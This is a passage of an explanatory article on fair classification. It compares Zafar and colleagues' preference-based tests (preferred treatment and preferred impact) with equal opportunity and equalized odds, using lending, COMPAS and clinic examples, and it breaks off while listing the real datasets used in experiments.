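# Preference-based fairness for classifiers: group benefit compared with equal opportunity

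## Classifiers, groups and the rates used to judge them

Fair classification is a field of machine learning research that studies whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, bail or medical treatment, are fair to different social groups. Most fairness standards compare groups with one another. Equal opportunity, for example, requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of a favourable decision. Preference-based standards instead require that each group do at least as well as it would under some other way of deciding. The same lender can meet one kind of standard and fail the other.

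### Labels, scores and cut-offs

A binary classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns one of two answers. A bank enters an applicant's income, debts and credit history, and the classifier returns "lend" or "refuse". The bank wants to know whether the applicant would repay. This is the true label, and the bank cannot see it when it decides. People with the positive true label, such as borrowers who would repay or defendants who would not reoffend if released, are called qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified.

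Most classifiers compute a score and then apply a cut-off. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the example of FICO scores, which US lenders use to predict default. The scores run from 300 to 850, a higher score means a greater likelihood of repayment, and the lender approves everyone above some cut-off. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives 620 as the usual cut-off for loans at the best rates, which corresponds to a default rate of 18%.

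The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification* that if both kinds are equally bad, a decision maker minimises errors by saying yes whenever the chance of a positive label exceeds one half. A lender's two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Suppose a bank gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default. A loan to someone who repays with probability p then earns p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds 2/3. In general, the cut-off is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. By this formula, a lender that breaks even at an 18% default rate must lose about four and a half times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

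The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups. It is usually one that has been a basis for unjust treatment, such as race, sex or religion.

### The bank's interest and the applicant's

The cut-off of 2/3 depends only on the bank's finances, not on what a loan is worth to the applicant. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, therefore distinguish the decision maker's utility, meaning its profit, from group benefit, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. They use overall accuracy as a stand-in for profit. They acknowledge that approving a future defaulter may cost a bank more than turning away a good borrower, but weight both errors equally for simplicity.

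Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, describe lending with three parties. Each borrower has their own utility from a loan, which can depend on whether they would repay. The bank cares only about revenue. A regulator cares about the welfare of the groups and can restrict the bank's choice of lending rules, but cannot observe the borrowers' utilities and has to assume some. The assumed utilities can be far from the real ones. *How to Avoid Harmful Algorithmic Fairness?* (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2021) points out that some applicants have other sources of money and some do not, and that a default can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. An approval is good for most applicants, but a count of approvals does not show how good it is, or whether it is good for someone who will default.

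### Four rates

Ŷ = 1 means the favourable decision, Y = 1 means the positive true label, and A is the group. Four rates describe how a classifier performs on a group a.

| Rate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all members who receive the favourable decision | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a) |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified members who receive it | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = a) |
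| False positive rate | Share of unqualified members who receive it | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, A = a) |
| Accuracy | Share of members for whom the decision matches the true label | P(Ŷ = Y given A = a) |

A group's selection rate equals its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the share of its members who are actually negative times its false positive rate. Two groups can therefore have different selection rates because their base rates differ, because the classifier's error rates differ between them, or both.

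Accuracy is the most familiar of the four, but it can mislead. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. Because such accidents are rare, the classifier is almost always right, but it is useless for telling who is at risk.

The word "positive" can also be confusing. In default prediction, analysts often label the bad outcome as positive, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, is a well-known case. The news organisation ProPublica compared the program's labels with what defendants later did, and de Raaij reproduces the figures. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of African Americans and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. If a low-risk label counts as the favourable decision and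 not reoffending as the positive true label, the true positive rates were 55.1% for African American defendants and 76.5% for white defendants. The false positive rates, meaning the shares of reoffenders labelled low risk, were 28.0% for African Americans and 47.7% for white defendants, so white defendants received the favourable label more often whether or not they reoffended.

A gap of this kind can arise even when the decision maker holds the groups to the same standard. De Raaij gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying, and assumes that the bank knows each person's chance exactly. In one group the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and in the other between 50% and 100%. The bank lends to about 44% of the people in the first group who would repay, and about 58% in the second. These true positive rates differ because each is an average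 over people on both sides of the cut-off, not just those at the margin, and a larger share of the first group's qualified people have chances below 75%.

### Treatment parity and impact parity

De Raaij's bank illustrates the difference between treatment parity and impact parity, which ordinary talk of "equal treatment" confuses. The bank decides only by the chance of repayment and never looks at the applicant's group. Zafar and colleagues call this treatment parity, meaning that the decision rule does not use group membership. Impact parity is a condition on results, requiring equal group benefit across groups. This is demographic parity, or equal selection rates, if all members are counted, and equal opportunity if only qualified members are. The bank has treatment parity but fails both versions of impact parity, with selection rates of 25% and 50%. A bank could close either gap by setting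 a different cut-off for each group, but it would then give up treatment parity.

A classifier can also satisfy treatment parity in form but not in substance, because deleting the column for sex or race from the data leaves many features that correlate with it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such feature reveals little, but the hundreds in a browsing history can together identify a person's sex fairly reliably. A classifier trained without the attribute may therefore make essentially the same decisions as one trained with it.

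US law has a similar pair of concepts. Disparate treatment is discrimination on the basis of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that appears neutral disproportionately burdens a protected group. The legal test for impact is looser than impact parity because it prohibits only effects that lack a legitimate justification. A lender with unequal selection rates can defend itself by showing a business reason, but those rates violate impact parity whatever the reason.

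Whether the impact test applies to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 is now in dispute. Federal regulations under the Act had recognised the test since 1977, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes them, reversed that position in April 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency concluded that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, noting that it lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other discrimination statutes. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. The National Urban League and another organisation sued to overturn the change on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. The ban on disparate treatment in lending remains in force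 whatever the outcome.

### A lending population

Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example in probabilities, which is restated here in head counts. A bank receives loan applications from two groups of 300 people, each with 100 applicants of type A, 100 of type B and 100 of type C. An applicant's type summarises everything the bank knows about them apart from group membership. The bank gains 1 per repaid loan and loses 2 per default, so it lends when the chance of repayment exceeds 2/3.

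| Group and type | Would repay | Would default | Bank's profit from lending to all 100 | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, type A | 75 | 25 | 25 | Lend |
| Group 0, type B | 75 | 25 | 25 | Lend |
| Group 0, type C | 25 | 75 | −125 | Refuse |
| Group 1, type A | 100 | 0 | 100 | Lend |
| Group 1, type B | 0 | 100 | −200 | Refuse |
| Group 1, type C | 0 | 100 | −200 | Refuse |

The bank holds everyone to the same standard of risk, but its rule lacks treatment parity because it uses group membership to estimate the chance of repayment. The bank lends to type B applicants in group 0 and refuses them in group 1. If the groups were men and women, a US lender that did this would be discriminating on the basis of sex.

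Without outside constraints, the bank makes 200 loans in group 0 and 100 in group 1. Borrowers repay 150 of the loans in group 0 and all of those in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 175/300, about 58% | 100/300, about 33% |
| Selection rate | 200/300 = 2/3 | 100/300 = 1/3 |
| True positive rate | 150/175 = 6/7 | 100/100 = 1 |
| False positive rate | 50/125 = 40% | 0/200 = 0 |
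| Accuracy | 225/300 = 75% | 300/300 = 100% |
| Bank's profit | 50 | 100 |

The accuracy figure for group 0 counts the 150 borrowers who repay and the 75 people of type C whom the bank refuses and who would have defaulted. A bank that cared only about accuracy would use a cut-off of one half and make the same decisions, because no type in either group has a chance of repayment between 25% and 75%. With real applicants, the most profitable decisions can differ from the most accurate ones. The example is also artificial because no real credit file sorts a group as cleanly as type sorts group 1.

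Which group is worse off depends on the rate used to compare them. Group 1 is worse off by selection rate, since its members are half as likely as those of group 0 to get a loan. But group 0 has the lower true positive rate, because one in seven of its qualified applicants is refused, while every qualified applicant in group 1 gets a loan.

Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Fifty people in group 0 receive loans and will default on them. They count as beneficiaries in the selection rate, are left out of the true positive rate, and count as errors in accuracy, though the borrowers themselves might disagree with all three.

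Standards also differ in what they compare the count with. Parity standards compare group 1's selection rate of one third with group 0's two thirds. Preference-based standards compare it with the share of group 1 that would get loans if the bank used another rule, called a reference policy. A group may have a lower selection rate than the other group and still do better than under any alternative the bank would consider, or it may reach the same rate as the other group but get fewer loans than before.

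## The case for equal opportunity

Equal opportunity compares groups only among their qualified members. The moral idea is that someone who would repay a loan has met the standard that matters, and should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, justify a condition on risk scores in a similar way, arguing that people who go on to behave alike should get comparable treatment. If defendants who will not reoffend get higher risk scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them.

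Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, link equal opportunity to the philosopher John Rawls. They also cite the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that equality of opportunity does nothing for people with stunted ambitions. The statistical version has the same weakness because it takes qualifications as they are at the time of the decision. A bank can give all applicants who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one, even if past discrimination has left far fewer such applicants in one group.

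### Two definitions

Hardt and colleagues turned the idea into two conditions. Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true label, the decision be independent of group membership:

P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = 1), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The condition for y = 1 equalizes true positive rates across groups, and the condition for y = 0 equalizes false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1. Under it, a lender must approve the same share of applicants who would repay in every group, but may approve different shares of those who would default.

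They object to demographic parity mainly because it can forbid a perfect classifier. In the lending population described earlier, a bank that could foresee every repayment would lend to 58% of group 0 and 33% of group 1. This violates demographic parity, though the bank has made no mistakes. Demographic parity also permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it lends to the same share of each. This can happen without any ill will if the lender has little data on one group.

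Ignoring group membership does not ensure fairness, because other features can reveal the group and a lender that uses one rule for everyone has little reason to learn how to judge a small group well. Under equal opportunity, a lender that cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones in one group must still approve the same share of good borrowers there as in other groups, so it will also approve more defaulters. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the group to the decision maker, who can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data.

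### Setting the cut-offs

Their method leaves the existing score alone and changes only how the lender uses it. For equal opportunity it has four steps:

1. For each group, work out the true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. Plotted against each other, they form the group's ROC curve.
2. Pick a target true positive rate.
3. Find the cut-off in each group that reaches the target.
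4. Add up the cost of the resulting errors, and repeat with other targets until the cost is as low as possible.

Equalized odds is harder to reach because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate have to match across groups. The groups' curves may meet only where the lender approves everyone or no one, but the lender can solve this by randomising. Suppose that in one group a cut-off of 600 gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, while a cut-off of 650 gives 50% and 10%. If the lender approves everyone above 650 and a random half of those between 600 and 650, the rates are 70% and 20%. Randomising can make a group's results worse than its curve but never better, so the group with the least informative scores limits how accurate the decisions can be for every group.

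If the original score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of being qualified, the method produces a classifier with the lowest expected loss of any that meet the same fairness condition. If the score is close to the best estimate, the classifier's expected loss is close to that minimum. The classifier lacks treatment parity because it uses group-specific cut-offs.

### The credit-score study

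Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They then calculated the most profitable cut-offs under five rules for a hypothetical lender that breaks even at a default rate of 18%.

| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
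|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; it sets the best cut-off for each group | 100% |
| Race blind | Use one cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approve the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black applicants who would not default had a much harder time getting loans than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed the gap. Equal opportunity closed it and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get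 for non-defaulters in every group.

The profit figures are illustrations, not estimates of what a real bank would lose. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account, rather than on a particular new loan, because its higher rate shows the differences between the rules more clearly. At the usual cut-off score of 620, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%.

### Disparate mistreatment

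Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, independently arrived at a closely related criterion. In their terms, a classifier has disparate mistreatment if its error rates differ between groups. Which error matters depends on the decision. They suggest equalising the rate at which courts detain people who would not reoffend when the decision is about bail, and the rate at which lenders refuse people who would repay when it is about loans. The refusal rate among people who would repay is one minus the true positive rate, so equalising it is the same as equal opportunity.

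Their method builds the condition into training. Equalising error rates directly is a hard optimisation problem, so they use a substitute. For each misclassified person, they measure how far that person lies on the wrong side of the classifier's dividing line, and they require this distance to have almost no correlation with group membership. The lender needs to know people's groups only during training, so the finished rule can also have treatment parity. In most of their tests on artificial data, the resulting rules were about five percentage points less accurate than those from methods that used group membership for each decision.

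They also tested the method on records of 5,278 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, the data behind the COMPAS dispute. The positive label in this test means reoffending. An ordinary classifier was right 66.8% of the time, but it wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 17% of white ones. It also missed 31% of black reoffenders and 61% of white ones. Constraining both errors reduced the racial gap in wrong predictions of reoffending from 18 points to 3 and the gap in missed reoffenders from 30 to 11, while accuracy fell to 66.1%. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues reduced both gaps to about one point, with accuracy of 64.5%. Both methods used race in this test.

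### When labels are wrong or missing

These methods require labels that show who is qualified, and those labels may be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as future arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, people who behave alike get different labels, and a classifier with equal error rates on those labels can still be unfair. The problem is worse in hiring data, where the label is often an earlier manager's opinion. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend demographic parity where past decisions are unreliable, since it doesn't require labels.

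*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that shows how hiring records can be misleading. They resampled the records so that the groups had equal base rates, and the usual measures then suggested parity. But data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

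A further difficulty for lenders is that they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. They can estimate the missing outcomes, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this distorts the measured true positive rate. The measured rate equals the real rate multiplied by the actual number of qualified people and divided by the number counted as qualified once the estimates are included. Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified applicants, and a bank approves 60 of them in each group. If the bank's records count 80 qualified people in one group and 100 in the other, the measured rates are 75% and 60%, though the real rate is 60% in both.

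Hardt and colleagues reply that all supervised learning needs reliable labels, and that choosing them takes knowledge of the field. The problem of unreliable labels is therefore not unique to equal opportunity, but demographic parity avoids it.

Good labels are not always enough to judge whether a classifier is fair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics. In the first, the best score combines a person's record with their group, or with a stand-in such as the language they speak at home, which looks like profiling. In the second, the best score uses only wealth, which determines who repays but differs between groups. No test that relies only on scores, labels and group membership can tell these cases apart. Enforcing equalized odds removes the profiling in the first case and amounts to affirmative action in the second. Hardt and colleagues conclude that violating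 equalized odds is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination, and that satisfying it does not prove fairness.

### Conflicts between parity criteria

Equalized odds and demographic parity conflict when base rates differ. If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), then

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

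The result is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is no better than a lottery, accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with an invented mortgage lender. Its applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. Each cell below gives the rate for experienced workers first, then the rate for young workers.

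| Lender's rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Equal opportunity with demographic parity | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

The last row shows that equal opportunity alone is compatible with demographic parity, but approved applicants in the two groups would then repay at different rates. Of the 1,800 experienced workers whom the lender approves, 1,400 (78%) would repay, compared with only 140 of the 600 young workers it approves (23%).

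Another conflict is with calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being qualified turn out to be qualified, and so on for every other value. When ProPublica criticised COMPAS for its unequal error rates, the developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can rarely meet both standards. A calibrated score can have the same average in both groups among qualified people, and also among unqualified people, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Approximate versions of these conditions conflict in the same way.

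Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when the groups' data differ, even if their base rates are equal, a classifier that passes any finite list of fairness tests will always fail some other test. Passing such a list therefore cannot certify a classifier as fair. They also note that in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers studying educational and employment tests found conflicts between fairness definitions.

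These theorems do not rule out equal opportunity. A lender can keep a calibrated score and set a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates match, but it then has to treat some people with the same score differently. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether fairness mainly means giving qualified people what they are owed or applying one standard of risk to everyone, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not take a side.

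De Raaij's bank, described earlier, applies a single risk standard and still fails equal opportunity. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) warns that comparing true positive rates can mislead when risk is spread differently within each group, as it is at this bank, and mentions an adjusted rate that Hegarty and colleagues proposed in 2025. A defender of equal opportunity can answer that a refusal harms a good borrower just as much whatever its cause, and that only the lender can improve the predictions.

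### Scarce resources and changing base rates

That answer is weaker when the number of places is fixed, because giving a place to one applicant means denying it to another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study decisions such as which patients get a specialist appointment. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments and two groups of equal size with equally many ill patients. In group 1 it can identify more than enough patients who are each 90% likely to be ill to fill every appointment. Records for group 2 are poor, so the clinic can only identify patients there who are each 10% likely to be ill, though it has more than enough of them too. If it gives every appointment to group 1, it finds about 90 ill patients. Equal opportunity requires it to find the same number in each group, so it must give 90 appointments to group 2 and 10 to group 1, and it finds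 only about 18. The total approaches zero as the records for group 2 get worse.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a repair they call achievable equal opportunity. For each group, it compares the number of qualified people who receive the resource with the number who would receive it if the whole supply went to that group. In the example, the clinic could find at most 90 ill patients in group 1 or 10 in group 2. Splitting the appointments evenly reaches half of each maximum and finds 50 ill patients in total. With two groups and enough freedom in choosing the rule, the repaired criterion always preserves at least half of the best possible total.

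Equal opportunity is easier to maintain than demographic parity when base rates change by different amounts in different groups, as when a recession hits one group harder. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies this case, assuming that within each group, the data for qualified people look the same as before, as do the data for unqualified people. A classifier's true and false positive rates then stay the same, so if it met equal opportunity or equalized odds before the change, it still does. Its selection rates change with the base rates, so a useful classifier that met demographic parity will usually stop doing so. In the paper's simulations, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 percentage points, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Equal opportunity is no longer guaranteed if the recession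 also changes which kinds of people default, for example by bankrupting people with long and spotless credit histories.

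## The case for group preference: preferred treatment and preferred impact

Equal opportunity and demographic parity both judge a group's results by comparing them with another group's. Zafar and colleagues argue that this can be too strict. A rule that equalizes two groups' results may be less accurate than an unequal rule and approve fewer people in both groups, in which case both would prefer the unequal rule. They propose accepting differences between groups as long as no group would prefer a different set of decisions.

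Preference-based fairness requires some account of what a group wants. For Zafar and colleagues, a group prefers whichever classifier gives the favourable decision to the largest share of its members. In the slides for a conference talk, they compare three classifiers that would approve 10%, 30% and 15% of a group, and the group prefers the one that approves 30%.

### Two ways to count benefit

B_a(f) is the benefit that group a gets from rule f. It is the group's selection rate when everyone in the group is counted, and the group's true positive rate when only qualified members are counted. Zafar and colleagues illustrate the first with loans and the second with bail, where benefit is the share released among defendants who would not reoffend.

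Impact parity requires B_a(f) = B_b(f) for every pair of groups a and b. When benefit is the true positive rate, this is equal opportunity, so equal opportunity is one of the standards that the preference tests relax. The definitions allow benefit to be either the true positive rate or the selection rate, but Zafar and colleagues use only the selection rate in their training method and experiments. In *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, Zafar (2019) still lists a preference-based counterpart to equal error rates as future work.

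### The two tests

Preferred treatment applies when a decision maker has group-specific classifiers, f_a for group a and f_b for group b. It requires

B_a(f_a) ≥ B_a(f_b) for every pair of groups a and b.

Both sides of the inequality measure the share of group a that would be approved. The left side uses group a's own rule, and the right side uses group b's rule, as if everyone in group a had applied as a member of group b. Suppose a bank approves 40% of women under its rule for women and 60% of men under its rule for men. The 20-point gap does not matter for this test. If the men's rule would approve 35% of the women, women are better off with their own rule and the bank passes the test for women. If the men's rule would approve 45% of them, the bank fails because women would be better off under that rule.

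Preferred impact compares a classifier with a reference policy g that satisfies impact parity:

B_a(f_a) ≥ B_a(g_a) for every group a.

Under preferred impact, if the reference policy approves half of each group, a bank may approve 55% of one and 80% of the other, but not 45% and 90%. The same test can be applied to qualified applicants alone. Suppose a lender's equal opportunity rule approves 70% of good borrowers in each group, and an alternative rule would approve 75% in one group and 90% in the other. Preferred impact permits the switch because good borrowers in both groups gain, while equal opportunity forbids it because the two rates differ by 15 points.

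Each test relaxes a parity standard. If everyone faces the same rule, then f_a and f_b are identical and the two sides of the first inequality are equal, so any classifier with treatment parity also satisfies preferred treatment. A classifier with impact parity likewise satisfies preferred impact when it serves as its own reference. Enlarging the set of allowed rules cannot make the most accurate one less accurate, so in principle the best rule with preferred treatment is at least as accurate as the best with treatment parity, and the best rule with preferred impact is at least as accurate as its reference policy.

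### Envy and bargaining

Both tests come from the economics of fair division. Economists call a division of goods envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. Zafar and colleagues apply the idea to groups instead of individuals, and to rules instead of shares. The second change makes the test much easier to pass. A person with a small slice of cake will usually envy a neighbour with a large one, but a group with a low approval rate envies another group only if that group's rule would approve more of the first group's members. Zafar and colleagues argue that group-specific rules that pass this test also avoid the charge of "reverse discrimination", since no group would do better under another group's rule.

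Preferred impact draws on John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which two parties can divide some extra resources if they agree on how. If they don't agree, each is left with a fallback called the disagreement point. Zafar and colleagues treat the two groups' benefits under the parity classifier as the disagreement point and look for a classifier that gives both groups at least as much. Nash's theory selects one agreement using axioms such as Pareto-optimality, which means that neither party can gain without the other losing. Under preferred impact, the decision maker instead chooses the most accurate classifier that meets the minimum for both groups, so accuracy determines how any extra benefit is divided.

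The disagreement point also fits lending less well than it fits bargaining. When wage talks fail, the circumstances determine what each side is left with. Nothing similar makes the parity classifier the fallback for a bank and its applicants, so somebody has to choose it.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy raise two objections from the literature on envy. The first is Holcombe's argument that freedom from envy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. The second is that deciding whether an envy-free and Pareto-efficient allocation exists can be computationally very hard, even when preferences are simple. The second objection is weaker here because the hardness result concerns indivisible goods, which only one person can have. A bank can always avoid envy by giving every group the same rule, though finding the most accurate envy-free option is still difficult. Holcombe's objection is more serious,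 and the example that Zafar and colleagues use to introduce their tests supports it.

### Men, women and two features

In one example, 300 men and 300 women apply, and 100 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. One feature separates qualified from unqualified women, and a different feature separates qualified from unqualified men. Every decision rule must use a straight line to separate accepted applicants from rejected ones.

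| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| One rule for everyone, with equal selection rates | 22% | 22% | 72% |
| A separate rule for each sex | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The single rule relies on the feature that works for women and rejects every man, including the 100 who are qualified. Equalising the selection rates gets some men approved, but mainly by rejecting qualified women. The separate rules make no mistakes and pass both tests. Neither sex would get any approvals under the other's rule, and both have a higher approval rate than the 22% they would have under the parity rule. Zafar and colleagues call the second row a "tragedy of impact parity", because abandoning parity would leave men, women and the decision maker better off.

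The rule in the first row also satisfies preferred treatment. It rejects all men, but it applies to everyone, so men have no other group's rule to prefer. Any single rule for everyone satisfies preferred treatment in this way, however badly it suits one group. Such a rule can still infer sex from other features, as a reviewer of the paper by Zafar and colleagues pointed out.

The example is also weaker evidence against parity than it looks. The second row is so inaccurate because it satisfies both treatment parity and demographic parity. With a separate line for each sex, the decision maker could approve the 100 qualified men and 100 of the qualified women, giving equal selection rates of 33% and an accuracy of 83%.

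The separate rules satisfy equal opportunity, since they approve every qualified man and every qualified woman, making both true positive rates 100%. The classifier in the second row violates it, because its accuracy and selection rates imply that it approves about 67 of the 100 qualified men and 67 of the 200 qualified women. Hardt and colleagues had already objected that demographic parity can forbid a perfect classifier, and they concluded that true positive rates should be equal instead. The example supports that conclusion as strongly as it supports preferred impact.

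### Training the classifiers

Zafar and colleagues train one linear classifier for each group. Each classifier gives a person a score, w_a · x, which is a weighted sum of their features, and approves everyone whose score is above zero. Ideally, training would find the weights that produce the fewest errors while keeping the number of approvals in each group high enough. But errors and approvals are counts, which change in jumps as the weights change. Most small adjustments leave both counts the same, so they don't show which way to move the weights.

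They replace both counts with smoother quantities. They replace the number of errors with a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, which is small when a score is well on the correct side of zero and grows as the score moves to the wrong side. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest point, so a computer that keeps moving downhill will reach it. They also add a penalty on large weights to stop the classifier from fitting noise in the data.

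In place of the number of approvals they use a ramp function, max(0, score), which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive scores alone. The constraint for preferred impact is then

sum of max(0, w_a · x) ≥ sum of max(0, v_a · x),

where both sums run over the members of group a in the training data and v_a holds the weights of the reference policy. The right side is a fixed number that the computer works out in advance. For preferred treatment, the right side uses the other group's weights, w_b, which the computer is still choosing, so it has to train all the groups' classifiers together.

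The problem is still not convex with the ramp, because the constraints require a convex function to stay above some level, and a convex problem can only require it to stay below one. This makes it a convex-concave program. Solvers usually handle these by replacing the curve that makes the problem nonconvex with a straight line, solving the easier problem, and repeating from the new solution. In a workshop version of the paper, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the best solution.

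The ramp has its own weakness because it adds up scores instead of counting people. Suppose one rule gives a single member of a group a score of 8 and everyone else a negative score, while another gives five members a score of 1 each. The ramp totals are 8 and 5, so the first rule counts as more generous, though it approves one person and the second approves five. Doubling all of a rule's weights also doubles its ramp total without changing any decision. The loss and the penalty on large weights discourage such solutions but do not rule them out.

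A reviewer asked for a demonstration that a good solution to the approximate problem also solves the original one well. The published paper does not contain one, and *Envy-Free Classification* (2018), which develops a related criterion for individuals, describes that paper's technical results as purely empirical. Zafar later called the constraints "merely proxies" for approval rates and said that they may not give the best trade-off with accuracy.

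Zafar and colleagues check the actual approval rates when they choose the size of the penalty. On real data, they accept a rule if each group's benefit on held-out records is within 90% of the target and no more than 3 percentage points away from it, because stricter limits sometimes produced benefits far from the target. A rule can therefore pass while leaving a group slightly worse off than the definition allows. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) found in *Fairness without Harm* that the method can violate groups' preferences even on its training data.

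The method extends to some non-linear classifiers, such as support vector machines with curved boundaries. Zafar and colleagues leave neural networks and decision trees to future work.

### Results on artificial data

For their main test on artificial data, Zafar and colleagues generated 20,000 people with two features each, about half of them qualified. They assigned more of the qualified people to group 1. They trained five classifiers. The parity classifier is a single rule that satisfies both treatment parity and demographic parity, and is the reference policy for preferred impact. Figures in brackets show the share of a group that the other group's rule would approve.

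| Classifier | Accuracy | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, no constraint | 87% | 16% (20%) | 85% (77%) |
| Parity | 57% | 51% | 49% |
| Preferred treatment | 87% | 20% (17%) | 84% (83%) |
| Preferred impact | 76% | 58% (21%) | 86% (96%) |
| Both preference tests | 73% | 58% (43%) | 97% (96%) |

The parity classifier is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Preferred treatment does not reduce accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, but it also changes almost nothing. The constraint eliminates the four-point gain group 0 could have made by switching to group 1's rule, but group 0's members still have a 20% chance of approval, compared with 84% for group 1.

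Preferred impact raises group 0's approval rate from 16% to 58% by approving unqualified members of the group, which lowers accuracy. The parity classifier does this too, and it also refuses qualified members of group 1. Group 0 needed an approval rate of only 51% to match the reference policy. The constraint applies to ramp totals and does not control approvals exactly, so it can easily overshoot in this way.

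The preferred impact rule fails preferred treatment because group 1, which is already ahead, would do better under group 0's rule. Group 1's benefit is 86% under its own rule and would be 96% under group 0's, which had to be lenient to reach the floor. Imposing both tests removes this preference by raising group 1's benefit to 97%, which widens the gap between the groups from 28 points to 39.

A smaller test with 4,000 people and a non-linear classifier gave similar results. Separate rules without constraints were 96% accurate, and parity lowered this to 61%. Preferred treatment reached 93% and preferred impact 84%. Here the preferred impact rule also satisfied the preferred treatment condition.

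### Results on COMPAS, incomes and police stops

Zafar and colleagues repeated the comparison on three real datasets, averaging over five random splits into training and test records:

- **COMPAS.** The classifier uses the Broward County records described earlier. The benefit is a prediction that a defendant will not reoffend within two years.
- **Adult.** The classifier predicts whether 45,222 people earn more than $50,000 a year, as 31% of the men and 11% of the women do. The benefit is a prediction of high income.
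- **Stop-and-frisk.** The classifier predicts whether pedestrians whom New York police stopped in 2012 were carrying a weapon. The benefit is a prediction that they were not.

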